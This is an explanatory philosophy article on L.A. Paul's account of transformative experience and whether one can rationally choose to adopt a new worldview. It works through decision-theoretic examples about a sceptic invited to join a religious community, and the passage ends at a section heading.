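# Transformative experience and the rationality of adopting a new worldview

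## What transformative experiences and changes of worldview are

A transformative experience is one that changes both what a person knows and what that person cares about. Philosophers who write about such experiences ask whether someone can rationally choose to become a person who sees the world differently, if only that later person can judge the result. L.A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, brought the question to wide attention with her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), which opens with the chapter *Becoming a Vampire*. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Other writers have since applied her ideas to illness, war, political change and religious conversion.

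The same question now comes up about AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Some people press others to take that risk seriously, and some press them to dismiss it. Either way, the listener may have to change not just one opinion but also what they count as evidence about the future.

### Epistemic and personal transformation

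Paul's concept of transformative experience has two parts. An epistemic transformation is a gain in knowledge, typically of what something is like, that a person could not have had without the experience. A personal transformation is a change in a person's core preferences, values or goals. Paul (2019) explains in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* that, strictly speaking, an experience is transformative only if it involves both.

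The usual illustration of epistemic transformation is a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white monitor. She learns all the physical information there is about colour vision, including which wavelengths stimulate the retina and how this leads someone to say "The sky is blue". When she leaves the room and sees colour, it seems obvious that she learns something. Jackson concluded that physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts, must be false. Many philosophers resist that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, some hold that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way, and others that she gains no factual knowledge at all. Paul's point does not depend on the dispute about physicalism. In a talk for the website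 Edge, Paul set it aside and made the more modest claim that experience gave Mary something no amount of reading or testimony had given her, including the ability to imagine red.

Paul's everyday example is the durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people call the king of fruits and others find repulsive. She had never tried one, and descriptions such as "eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer" did not tell her how it would taste to her. A traveller in Thailand might be offered ripe pineapple or ripe durian for breakfast. If she likes pineapple but has never eaten durian, she cannot choose by asking which taste she prefers. The choice matters very little, though, so she can toss a coin or order the durian out of curiosity.

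Much more is at stake in the vampire case. You have one chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. All your friends have already done it and love it. They say that modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens, and that a mere human cannot understand what the life is like. So, like the traveller with the menu, you don't know what the experience would be like, but the bite will also change what you want. Your friends' enthusiasm reflects the vampire preferences they now have, and Paul thinks it would be suspect to rely on their word alone.

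Paul argues that many people face a real choice with the same structure when they decide whether to have a first child. Much of what it is like to be a parent comes from the attachment to one particular child. Nobody can know what that attachment will be like before the child exists, because it depends on what the child turns out to be like. Parenthood can also change a person's priorities, so that someone who loved a child-free life comes to think being a parent is the best way to live.

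According to Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, Paul counts an experience as epistemically transformative only if it is of a new kind, with kinds sorted in an ordinary, fairly coarse way. Otherwise, biting into an apple would qualify, since nobody has tasted that exact apple before. Whether a kind of experience is new also depends on the person. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objected that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some idea of what parenthood is like. Paul replied that such a person may have had the relevant transformation earlier, in which case becoming a parent would not be transformative for her.

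Either kind of change can occur without the other. Smelling a new scent or hearing an unfamiliar birdsong teaches a person something that only experience could teach, but Randell classes such cases as merely epistemically transformative because the person's values stay the same. Cases of purely personal transformation are less clear-cut, but people's preferences do shift without any radically new experience, a point that Briggs presses against Paul and that Arvan takes up in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020). In an example from Derek Parfit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a young Russian socialist from an aristocratic family stands to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Having grown up among rich aristocrats,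 he can presumably imagine their life well enough, but he fears that he will come to want it.

The connection between the two changes is less clear. In Paul's account, the new knowledge usually drives the personal change. For example, a mother discovers what loving her child is like, and her priorities change as a result. But the two might also occur together, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists their order among the questions that empirical research has yet to answer. The order matters for religious and political cases, where a person's values could shift before they learn anything.

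Not every transformation begins with a decision. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, think that the literature has concentrated too much on people who calmly weigh their options. They add experiences forced on people, such as Primo Levi's imprisonment in Auschwitz, and unintended results of people's actions, such as losing the ability to walk after running into the road to save a child. They also argue that mundane experiences can add up over a long period to a change as large as any sudden one.

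### Worldviews, standards of evidence and expected value

A worldview is a connected set of basic beliefs about what the world is like and how it works. Typical examples are beliefs about whether God exists, whether everything consists of matter, and whether people have free will. A worldview need not be religious or form a complete system.

Worldview disagreements, which philosophers also call deep disagreements, depend on differences over fundamental principles of evidence or rationality. Most disagreements are "local", meaning that they do not depend on such differences. Ranalli (2020), in *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview*, gives the examples of friends who differ over a restaurant bill and cosmologists who differ over the fate of the universe. The cosmologists' dispute is local even though its subject is vast. Barker (2023), in *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust*,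 traces deep disagreements to fundamental differences in what people treat as reasons for belief.

A person's epistemic standards are the rules and starting assumptions they use to decide what counts as evidence and how strongly it counts. Suppose two people listen to a friend who felt the presence of God while praying. One treats the feeling as something like perception. The other thinks people would have such feelings whether or not God existed, so she takes the report as evidence about her friend but not about God. Ten more such reports would make the first listener more confident that God exists but wouldn't change the second listener's view.

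Philosophers measure that confidence as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A credence of 0 means certainty that a claim is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 is the right credence that a fair coin will land heads. Credences matter for action because, on the standard theory of rational choice, a person should weigh how good each outcome would be by how likely it is. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, describes the procedure Paul has in mind. For each option, the chooser assigns a value and a probability to every possible outcome, multiplies each value by its probability, and adds up the products to get the option's expected value. She then picks the option with the highest expected value.

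The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a bet on an American football team. A $100 bet brings a profit of $105 if the team wins and loses the $100 if it does not, and the chance of winning is 50 per cent. The expected value in dollars is:

0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.50

Not betting has an expected value of zero, so someone who follows this rule and cares only about the money should bet. The calculation requires both credences and values. Paul argues that some of the values are missing in a transformative choice, since part of an outcome's value depends on what it is like for the person to live it. A change of worldview may also create a problem for the credences, because the standards that produced them could change too.

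### Conversion

Conversion, in the broad sense, is a change of worldview, sudden or gradual, religious or not. The classic psychological account, from the American psychologist and philosopher William James, is narrower. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), James treated a mind as a collection of groups of ideas, each gathered around some aim. At any moment one group is "hot" and the person acts from it, while the others leave the person cold. If one group becomes permanently hot, it is "the habitual centre of his personal energy". For James, a person is converted when religious ideas move from the edge of his consciousness to this centre and religious aims become the usual source of his actions.

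James gave the example of a President of the United States who goes camping. The President exchanges one whole system of ideas for another, and people who knew him only in office would hardly recognise him. Nobody calls this a transformation, because he soon goes back to work, but it would be one if he never went back. James also recalled that in his youth he heard his father read aloud from Lord Gifford's will, which founded a series of lectureships, and that it seemed as remote from his life as the planet Mars. Later he was giving the Gifford lectures himself and putting all his energy into them.

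Neither case requires the person to acquire a new belief, and neither does the case of Stephen Bradley, the American convert with whom James begins. Bradley thought he had already been converted at fourteen, when he seemed to see Christ in the room for about a second. Nine years later he went to hear a revival preacher and came away unmoved. That night his heart began to race, he felt overwhelmingly happy, and he ended up ready to defy "all the Deists and Atheists in the world". He had considered himself a Christian for years, though a hesitant one, but now his doubts were gone and Christianity had a different place in his life.

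James did not claim to know why the centre shifts when it does. He compared a mind to a building that weakens from within while habit keeps it standing, until a new perception or an emotional shock brings it down and the ideas settle into a more stable arrangement. Later research supports the gradual weakening more than the sudden collapse. *Religious conversion, transformative experience, and disagreement* (De Cruz, 2018) cites findings that most conversions are gradual, even among people who describe themselves as born-again Christians.

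James's description fits several changes that call for different kinds of justification. Someone who reads a newly found document and becomes more confident that a reported event took place has changed a belief, and her standards may have stayed exactly as they were. A change of standards goes deeper. Carel and Kidd borrow an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a person moves from thinking that science alone is sufficient to an "abiding wonder" at a world too complex or mysterious for science to describe exhaustively. As they point out, this is more than an addition to the person's stock of beliefs. A change of values is different again. Thomas Aquinas had a religious experience late in life and afterwards judged his own great works of theology to be "straw". He was a Christian before and after, so the most obvious change was in what he thought worth doing. (Faulkner (2020),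 in *The nature and rationality of conversion*, allows that a large enough change in beliefs, values or preferences may count as a conversion.)

De Cruz argues that conversion is transformative in Paul's sense. It transforms a person's system of beliefs, which she counts as an epistemic transformation, and it changes the person's goals, feelings, attitudes and sense of what life means, though not so much their personality traits. She seems right about the personal change, but the epistemic claim needs more care, because Paul defines epistemic transformation as a gain in knowledge, and nobody can know something false. A man who joins a deluded sect learns what it is like to believe its doctrines and to belong to it, much as the traveller in Thailand learns what durian tastes like, but he does not learn that the doctrines are true.

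### The invited sceptic

Suppose the members of a religious community invite a sceptic to live with them for a year. She has read their books and heard their arguments, and her credence in their central claims is about 0.05. The members admit that the arguments look weak from outside, but they tell her that the real evidence is available only to people who take part by praying at the set hours, sharing the work and keeping the fasts. They add that several of them arrived as sceptics too.

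During the year she might come across evidence that she would accept today, such as recoveries from illness that doctors she trusts cannot explain. Her credence would rise, and her present self could follow every step. Her standards might change instead, so that she came to treat a sense of presence during prayer as a perception of God, when today she would put it down to tiredness, music and good company. Or she might come to love the people and their way of life so much that the truth of the doctrines mattered little to her, with her credence still at 0.05. In a real community these changes would probably be mixed together, and she might be unable to say afterwards which had led to the others.

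If you knew that you would be happy as a vampire, you would know at least part of what you wanted to find out. The sceptic, however, could be sure that she would be happy during the year, and afterwards as a believer, and still not know whether there is a God. Perhaps the members know something that she can learn only by joining them, as Mary can learn what it is like to see colour only by leaving her room. But a community whose beliefs were entirely false could make her the same offer just as sincerely.

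## Paul's argument that some choices cannot be evaluated in advance

Besides wondering whether there is a God, the sceptic has a more practical question: would she be better off joining the community or keeping the life she has? Paul's argument in *Transformative Experience* is about choices like this one. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person compares the expected values of her options, so she must assign at least an approximate value to each outcome.
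2. In many major personal choices, an important part of an outcome's value is subjective, meaning that it depends on what it is like for her to live that outcome.
3. She must assess this subjective value by imagining the outcome from the inside.
4. She cannot imagine a transformative outcome in this way until she has lived it.
5. So she cannot rationally make a transformative choice by comparing what the outcomes would be like for her.

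Villiger traces the problem to three of Paul's assumptions about rational choice: that people choose by consulting values that really exist in their minds, that subjective value matters a great deal in these choices, and that people have to discover that value by mental simulation. Someone can resist Paul's conclusion by rejecting any of these assumptions, or by accepting all three but holding that people can imagine parenthood well enough beforehand.

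Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that nobody can rationally choose to have a child because of what they think it will be like. The same goes for people who stay childless because they expect to dislike parenthood. She does not say that having a child is irrational. Someone who wants an heir, or help on the farm, has a different kind of reason. Guessing the value of parenthood correctly does not make the choice rational, since the person may still have had no grounds for the guess. Paul also accepts that if someone who can't have children grieves because she thinks parenthood would have been the best life for her, her response is "not rational", though not wrong or blameworthy.

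Paul uses Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, to show that people who don't know what an experience is like also can't know how they will respond to it. Before she leaves the room, Mary can't tell whether seeing red will delight or terrify her. Even if she knew that she would feel joy, she wouldn't know what joy at seeing red is like or how intense it would be. According to Paul, prospective parents are in the same position. They can't tell whether they will care less about their careers or whether they will love their cat as much as before.

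### A worked example

Suppose the sceptic tries to put numbers on her options. Her present life is worth 5 on some scale of her own. Joining the community has a part she can value fairly well: good company, useful work and low rent, minus the salary she would give up. She puts this at 3. But there is also what it would be like for her to live a life of prayer and fasting. If the value of that is *x*, then:

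value of joining = 3 + *x*

Joining is better than staying only if *x* is more than 2. Paul claims that the sceptic has no basis for saying whether it is. It could be 20 or −20. If she writes down 4 because it feels about right, she is making a mistake, because nothing she knows supports that number.

Critics reply that credences exist to deal with uncertainty of this kind. Suppose she has a credence of 0.7 that *x* is +10 and a credence of 0.3 that it is −10. The expected value of joining is then:

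3 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 7

Since 7 is more than 5, she should join. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) defend a reply like this in *Expecting the Unexpected*. They argue that a new experience can resemble familiar ones, which gives people partial knowledge of what it will be like, and that this is often enough for rational credences about how desirable they would find it.

Paul had considered a similar suggestion, which she credits to Harman. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, could list two outcomes, "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting", and reason from those. Paul answers that these descriptions don't supply the values of the outcomes. The person would need to know how intense the pleasure or disgust would be, and she can only learn that by tasting Vegemite.

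Decision theorists also have rules for people who can't assign probabilities, but these don't help either. A cautious person can use maximin, which compares the worst outcomes of her options. In the example, the worst outcome of joining is 3 − 10 = −7, so she should stay. An optimist can use maximax, which compares the best outcomes. The best outcome of joining is 13, so she should join. Paul thinks such rules work well enough when you are choosing between a plain steak and an unusual seafood dish in a restaurant, because you have eaten good and bad meals of both sorts. But both rules need the values +10 and −10, which Paul thinks the sceptic can't know.

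The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the bad outcome is −30 instead of −10 and the credences stay the same, joining is worth only 3 + 7 − 9 = 1, and the sceptic should stay. But the critics don't need exact figures. The sceptic has probably shared a house, gone hungry and sat through long silences, so she can be fairly sure that life in the community won't be like torture. If joining is worth more than 5 on every set of numbers she could reasonably defend, she can join without knowing *x*. If joining is better on some reasonable sets of numbers and staying is better on others, Paul's problem remains.

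### When preferences change

So far the sceptic's values have stayed fixed, but joining might change them too. Suppose she knew that after a year she would value life in the community at 12 and her old life at 1, whereas she now values them at 2 and 5. Even with nothing left to learn about the experience, she wouldn't know which pair of numbers to use. The usual advice to base a big decision on what you care about most doesn't help her, because the decision itself would change what she cares about.

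She also can't choose whatever she would be happy with afterwards. Paul (2019) points out in *Reply to Symposiasts* that people might seem very content after a frontal lobotomy, but that would not be a good reason to have one. In a real transformative choice, the sceptic would face both problems together, since she wouldn't know in advance which new preferences she would acquire.

The philosopher Krister Bykvist wants to separate the two problems. Paul replies that they can't be separated in life-defining choices, because the new knowledge is so profound that it changes the person. Her reply fits parenthood better than it fits Parfit's young Russian, who presumably has little new to learn about being rich. Paul proposes choosing for revelatory value, the value of finding out what an experience is like, whether it proves good or bad. Richard Pettigrew has proposed a model that weighs the values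 of a person's past, present and future selves.

### Decision theory without introspection

Many economists and decision theorists start from a person's preferences, not from values she finds by looking inward. If her preferences are consistent (for example, she prefers joining to staying, staying to emigrating, and therefore joining to emigrating), a theorist can describe her as maximising expected value. The numbers then summarise her preferences rather than explain them. On this view the sceptic can rationally join if she prefers to and her other preferences are consistent with that, without working out *x*.

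Villiger reports that Isaacs and Khan both object to Paul's argument. Isaacs holds that people choose by their current preferences, and that a transformative choice is just a choice under a lot of uncertainty. Other theorists use decision theory only to judge choices, not to guide how people make them. In Villiger's example, someone decides to start trying for a child if it rains on their next birthday. That is a silly way to decide, but on their view the choice is still rational if having a child maximises expected value for that person.

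Paul concedes that decision theorists often treat their theory as a tool for evaluation, and she doesn't regard her argument as a criticism of the theory. She is interested in how people should deliberate. But she denies that preferences can guide a choice where values could not. In a reply that Villiger quotes, she argues that someone who cannot grasp what an outcome would be like lacks the beliefs and desires needed for a real preference about it.

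The critics seem right that the formal theory permits the sceptic to join, but it also permits her not to. She wanted help forming a preference, and requiring her preferences to be consistent gives her very little.

### Reasons that do not depend on what it is like

People also have other reasons for their major choices. The sceptic might join because the community runs a hospice that badly needs staff. Chang, Bykvist and Stefánsson, among others, argue that such reasons can be enough for a rational choice, and often are. Bykvist and Stefánsson say that Paul's problem arises only for a "texture fetishist", someone for whom an outcome's value depends very largely on what it is like to experience it. Kauppinen goes further and treats subjective value as irrelevant. He thinks people should base these choices on something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments.

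Paul's main reply is that the unknown part of an outcome's value could outweigh, or "swamp", everything else. However much a person wants to pass on her genes, parenthood might be so wonderful or so awful for her that this wish hardly matters. Villiger also defends this position, arguing that an outcome's unknown subjective value can always swamp the value a person can assess.

But it matters how likely this is. Suppose the hospice raised the known part of joining from 3 to 50. Staying would then be better only if *x* were below −45. That is possible, but if a bare possibility could block a rational choice, it would block nearly every choice that involves something new. Paul herself allows that foreigners offered a large reward for trying Vegemite could rationally try it for the money. She thinks parenthood is different because the stakes are so high and what it is like to have the child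 will probably swamp the other considerations. That is a claim about how much these experiences matter to people, and showing that swamping is possible doesn't establish it. Villiger also considers it an open question which choices subjective value can swamp.

A choice can also be rational because the alternative is bad enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKinnon makes this point about gender transition. Many trans people suffer from severe depression before transitioning and are at risk of suicide, so it can be rational for them to transition even if they don't know exactly what it will be like. Paul replies that people who choose this way are not choosing based on what the experience will be like. That is true, but it means her argument doesn't apply to their choice.

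Paul's reply to the charge of fetishism is more persuasive. She describes a man born blind who is considering an operation that would let him see. He could then watch films and sunsets with his family. But he would lose some of his skill in getting around, which depends on hearing and bodily awareness he has trained all his life, and his new sight would not fully replace that skill. No moral principle determines what he should do. It would be strange to call him a fetishist for wanting to know what each life would be like before he gives one up. So Paul's problem is most serious when a person's other reasons leave the choice open, and it may not arise when those reasons are enough to decide it.

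### Authenticity

Even if subjective value matters, people may not have to imagine an outcome to assess it. They might instead use surveys of how happy other people were with it, for example. Paul answers that a choice should be authentic as well as rational. In her teaching guide to the book, she describes authenticity as self-governance "informed by knowledge via experiential or imaginative acquaintance" with the options.

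Paul illustrates this with a woman called Sally, who has always thought that having a child would make her happy. Sally reads research which finds that parents with children at home are, by many measures, less satisfied with their lives on average. Paul calls these findings mixed and controversial, but in her example Sally accepts them and decides to remain childless for that reason alone. Paul finds this bizarre, because Sally's own feelings about having a child have played no part in the decision. Another woman, Lisa, has never wanted children and makes the same decision based on the same research. Her wishes agree with the evidence, but they play no part in her choice either. Paul concludes that prospective parents can choose rationally only by ignoring their own feelings.

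Paul allows exceptions. Nobody needs to imagine being attacked by sharks before refusing to swim with them. *Transformative experiences, rational decisions and shark attacks* discusses this case as a difficulty for her, since an attack would be transformative and the decision to avoid it is plainly rational. Villiger notes another exception: when science can predict very accurately how good or bad an outcome will be, as with the long-term effects of heroin, a person can authentically rely on that prediction. These exceptions weaken the claim that people must imagine an outcome before they can value it, since at most they must do so when they lack good enough evidence of another kind.

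Khan objects that if an authentic preference requires Sally to imagine what having a child is like, and she can't, then her original wish for a child was not authentic, so the research cannot have forced her to give up an authentic preference. Paul could reply that the wish was at least Sally's own, but then authenticity would no longer depend on imagination.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael questions the ideal itself. In *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* (2019), Ismael points out that people's lives change constantly in ways they could not have predicted. Someone might go to a yoga class to support a friend with Parkinson's disease and, three months later, want to leave the CIA and open a studio. For Ismael, living authentically means being open to such changes. Entering a marriage in good faith, for example, involves expecting it to change you.

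Paul largely agrees. In her reply, she describes an authentic chooser as someone who understands that the choice may change who she is in ways she can't foresee. This ideal is more attractive than the definition in the teaching guide, but it is also much less demanding, since the sceptic could meet it without having any idea what *x* is.

### Similar experience and imagination

Other critics think people can imagine more than Paul allows. Harman gives the example of caring for a much younger sibling, and Krishnamurthy suggests that babysitting, or even raising a cat, has something in common with parenthood. Sharadin starts from facts that are not about experience, such as that new parents usually lack sleep and money. Many people, including philosophy graduate students, already know what that is like.

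Paul replies that looking after other people's children is different in kind. It can teach someone how to hold a baby or change a nappy, but not what it is like to create and raise her own child, and it doesn't set off the same hormonal changes. Comparing an unfamiliar experience to another one also helps only someone who has had that other experience. Being told that Vegemite tastes somewhat like Marmite means little to someone who has tasted neither.

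Other critics attribute the difficulty to weak imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amy Kind thinks imagining parenthood is harder than imagining a first evening of babysitting but is the same sort of task, and a person with a good imagination can work up from imagining babysitting to imagining parenthood. Nomy Arpaly blames our "crappy" imaginations, which leave out details. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. We also overrate what we can imagine. A depressed person's family may not believe what she tells them because they are sure they know what being sad is like.

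Ismael also thinks that ignorance of what a life will be like comes in degrees. Paul models the chooser on Mary, who has never seen colour, but someone deciding whether to marry, or to move from Tucson to New York, has some idea of what the new life will be like. Ismael thinks people can train themselves to imagine such lives from the inside.

Paul accepts that training helps but doubts that it can take anyone far enough. She imagines telling a Vietnam veteran that you know what it was like to fight there because you have seen a graphic film about the war. The veteran would rightly object, but the film might have taught you enough to know that you didn't want to go. To choose, you need to know which option is better, and this usually takes less than knowing fully what each is like. The sceptic can tell which is better if she can narrow *x* down to between 4 and 12, because every value in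 that range is above 2, but not if she can only narrow it down to between −6 and 12. The critics' argument is weak for a person who would gain a new sense, and much stronger for someone who has brought up her younger brothers.

### How well people forecast their happiness

If transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine, people should be especially bad at predicting how they will feel after them. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested this with existing psychological research. In a typical study of affective forecasting, one group predicts how happy they will be after an event, such as a football game or a medical diagnosis, and another group reports how happy they are afterward. The difference between predicted and reported happiness is the error.

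Mathony and Messerli sorted the 84 studies in an earlier meta-analysis by whether the event was transformative in Paul's sense. They excluded many, including roughly 30 per cent that measured particular emotions rather than happiness in general. This left 4 studies of transformative events, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of other events, with 4,104. They compared the average error in the two groups, relative to how widely people's answers varied.

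| Type of event | Studies | Participants | Average error (Hedges's *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 4 | 926 | 0.706 |
| Not transformative | 44 | 4,104 | 0.697 |

By the usual rule of thumb, both errors are medium-sized. The difference between them was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.49). A study can miss a real difference because it is too small, so Mathony and Messerli also tested whether the two errors were close enough to count as equal. They set the limit at 0.24, the smallest effect they found described as clinically relevant, and the difference was well within it. They conclude that Paul's main argument is mistaken if affective forecasting is a fair test of the kind of imagining she has in mind.

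Mathony and Messerli admit that they can't rule out that participants thought about people in general instead of imagining themselves in the situation. They also assume that a happiness scale can measure subjective value, which Paul might not accept. Only four of the studies were about transformative events, and having thousands of participants doesn't make up for that.

Most studies of this kind compare one group's average prediction with another group's average report. If half of a group of new parents were much happier than they expected and half were much less happy, the average prediction could be exactly right even though every parent was wrong. But Paul's argument is about what an individual can know about her own case.

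The result still counts somewhat against Paul, because it shows no sign of the special difficulty she describes. But it gives little reason to trust imagination, since people made sizeable errors about both kinds of event. Perhaps parenthood is no harder to predict than other things because people are bad at predicting those too.

### From experiences to beliefs

All this concerns the sceptic's choice to join. Her question about God is different, since people normally hold a belief because it seems true to them, not because of what it is like to hold it. Even if she were certain that *x* was +10, she would have a reason only to move in, not to think the doctrines true, unless she believed that a false religion could not be so rewarding. Similarly, a patient waiting for a test result doesn't find out whether she is ill by imagining how it would feel to believe she is well.

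The parts of Paul's argument that concern subjective value apply to the life that comes with a belief, but not to the question of what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Saul, who was converted on the road to Damascus and lived completely differently afterward as the apostle Paul. Someone considering a conversion like his may have no idea what that life would be like. This is a reason to hesitate about living that life, but it has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

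Something like the problem of the unknown *x* does come up for beliefs, because the members say that their best evidence is available only to those who take part. The sceptic can't examine it yet, but she can ask how likely she would be to have such an experience if there were a God and how likely if there were not. Suppose she thinks that a year of prayer would give her a sense of presence with a probability of 0.8 if God exists and 0.4 if not. If she then had the experience, her credence should rise from 0.05 to:

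(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 0.095

If the sceptic thinks the experience is equally likely whether or not the members' doctrines are true, her credence should stay at 0.05, however vivid the experience is. She can work this out before she joins, without knowing what the experience is like. Paul could object that the sceptic learns as little from the phrase "a sense of presence" as someone who has never tasted Vegemite learns from "delicious", and that she can't assign sensible probabilities to an experience she can't conceive of. This is a fair point, but the members would have to explain why an indescribable part of the experience should be evidence for their doctrines in particular.

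The problem of changing preferences carries over more directly, because the year of prayer might change the sceptic's epistemic standards. The 0.8 and the 0.4 are her present estimates, but afterwards she might think that such an experience would hardly ever occur if there were no God, and the same year would then seem to her strong evidence. A change in preferences may involve no mistake, since a person who comes to love a life of prayer need not have been wrong to love her old life. But the sceptic's earlier and later estimates of how often people have such experiences in a world without God can't both be right, and she would have to use one set of standards or the other to decide between them.

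## Choosing for discovery and choosing for a future self

The sceptic still has to decide whether to move in. She doesn't know what life in the community would be like for her, and she can't count on keeping her present preferences. Paul says she should ask herself whether she wants to find out what that life is like. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, would have her combine her present values with those she may come to hold.

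### Choosing to find out

On Paul's proposal, the traveller in Thailand asks whether she wants to discover what durian tastes like, instead of whether it would taste good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person facing a transformative choice asks whether she wants to discover what her life will be like and who she will become. She can know she wants this without knowing what she will discover. Her choice is then rational, because it follows from a preference she already has, and authentic, because the curiosity is her own.

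Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this proposal. One reason is that the unknown value *x* could swamp the value of finding out. In the earlier calculation, joining was worth 3 + *x* and staying was worth 5. If finding out is worth 4 to the sceptic, joining is worth 7 + *x*, and she should still stay if *x* is below −2. Villiger points out that if an unknown *x* can outweigh a person's other reasons, Paul needs to explain why it couldn't outweigh curiosity too.

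Pettigrew adds that redescribing the choice as one about discovery does not change its outcomes. The only way to discover how durian tastes is to eat it, so a traveller who chooses discovery gets the same breakfast as one who chooses durian. If the taste mattered before, it still matters. Pettigrew thinks deciding by novelty alone makes no more sense than deciding by moral value alone or beauty alone.

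It is also unclear what kind of value discovery has. If its value lies in how discovering feels, it is subjective, and the sceptic can't know how much of it she would get. If its value lies in something else, such as having a wider range of experience, it is the same sort of reason as the hospice's need for staff, which Paul thinks an unknown *x* could outweigh. Paul might reply that people can know what discovery is like without knowing what they will discover. A traveller who has tried forty strange fruits knows how much she enjoys finding out what a new one is like, but the sceptic has probably never discovered anything by changing her whole life.

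Curiosity doesn't help someone choose between options that would all satisfy it. If the sceptic has to choose between joining the community and having a child, for example, either would show her a new kind of life. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that Paul's account provides no way to value one revelation more than another. The sceptic could try to rank the options herself, but she would need to know something about what each would reveal.

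Curiosity can also seem the wrong motive for a choice that affects other people. Someone who marries to see what marriage is like shows little concern for their spouse. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Paul could call this a moral objection, which would apply equally to marrying out of self-interest. That seems right, and it leaves curiosity as a good reason to order durian or spend a weekend with the community.

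### Curiosity as a reason to adopt a worldview

The sceptic can study the community's worldview by spending a weekend with it. She can read its books, follow its daily schedule and ask its members what they feel when they pray, without sharing their beliefs. To adopt the worldview, she would have to come to think its doctrines are true, and curiosity gives her no reason to think so, since a false worldview would satisfy it just as well.

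Study may not be able to teach the sceptic what it is like to sing a psalm to someone she believes is listening, even if she sings every one of them. If she values that knowledge for its own sake, she has some reason to want the belief. But a curious person normally expects to come back and compare the new experience with the old, as a visitor to a foreign country can. The sceptic might not be able to, because adopting the belief could change the standards she would use for the comparison.

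Curiosity is a better basis for deciding what she looks into first. There are more worldviews than anyone can study, so she may reasonably start with one that interests her. Curiosity can also be a reason to take part in practices that might change her mind, if she thinks they might teach her something true. But she is then relying on an estimate of how likely they are to mislead her, which she can't get from curiosity.

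### Adding up the values of different selves

Pettigrew came to the subject through his own decision about whether to adopt a child, which he had struggled with for over a decade. He knew that adopting would leave him less time for his friends, and he disliked the idea. But he had seen some of his friends come to value time with their children more than time with their friends after becoming parents. He realized the same might happen to him, and he didn't know whether to decide by his current values or by the ones he might acquire.

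His method has four steps:

1. List the possible futures, including what the chooser would value in each one.
2. Assign each future a credence, given the option she is considering.
3. For each future, take the values that her past, present and future selves would give it, and average them using weights that add up to 1.
4. Use these averages and credences to work out each option's expected value in the usual way, and choose the option with the highest.

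Suppose the sceptic now values joining at 2 and staying at 8. If she joins, she will come to value life in the community at 9. If she stays, she will go on valuing her present life at 8. Leave her past selves out for the moment, and let *w* be the weight of her present self, so that her future self has a weight of 1 − *w*. Then:

value of joining = 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

value of staying = 8*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8

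Joining is better than staying only if 9 − 7*w* is more than 8, so *w* must be below 1/7. If the two selves have equal weight, joining is worth 5.5, which is less than 8, so she should stay.

The convert's opinion of her old life plays no part in this, because each self values only the life in which it exists. The convert might look back with horror and value her old life at −20, but if the sceptic does not convert, she will never exist to hold that opinion.

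The threshold depends on how much the future self gains. In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri is choosing between a job as a conservation officer, which she now values at 5, and one as a police officer, which she values at 3. Police work tends to make people value conformity more, and if she joined, she would come to value the job at 10. She should join if her present self's weight is below 5/7, so she can give her present self more than twice the weight of her future self and still choose the police.

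The sceptic has assumed that joining is certain to change her. If the probability of the change is *p*, and otherwise she goes on valuing the community at 2, then:

value of joining = 2 + 7*p*(1 − *w*)

Even if she gave her present self no weight, *p* would have to be above 6/7, or about 0.86. With a weight of 0.1 for her present self, it would have to be above 0.95, so a small chance that the life won't suit her is enough to keep her at home.

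### Where the credences come from

A person who can't imagine what she would come to value can ask people who have already changed. Pettigrew imagines that 10 per cent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. Someone who used these proportions as credences would value becoming a parent at:

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

Paul considers such a choice inauthentic because it relies on other people's values. Pettigrew replies that the chooser is using the figures as evidence about her own values, unlike someone who lets the majority settle a moral question because they lack the courage to judge for themselves.

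The philosopher Sarah Moss has a different worry. She thinks credences should guide an important decision only if they amount to knowledge, and statistics about a large group may not give a person knowledge about herself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, half of all people who experience childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't apply the 50 per cent figure to herself.

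Pettigrew answers that this standard is too high. A doctor may know that a treatment cured 98 per cent of patients in a trial without knowing how well it works in people exactly like her patient. She would like better evidence, but she can still act on what she has. Pettigrew is right that people often have to choose on such evidence. But given Moss's point, the sceptic should ask how much she has in common with the people who joined and stayed.

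### What could justify a weight

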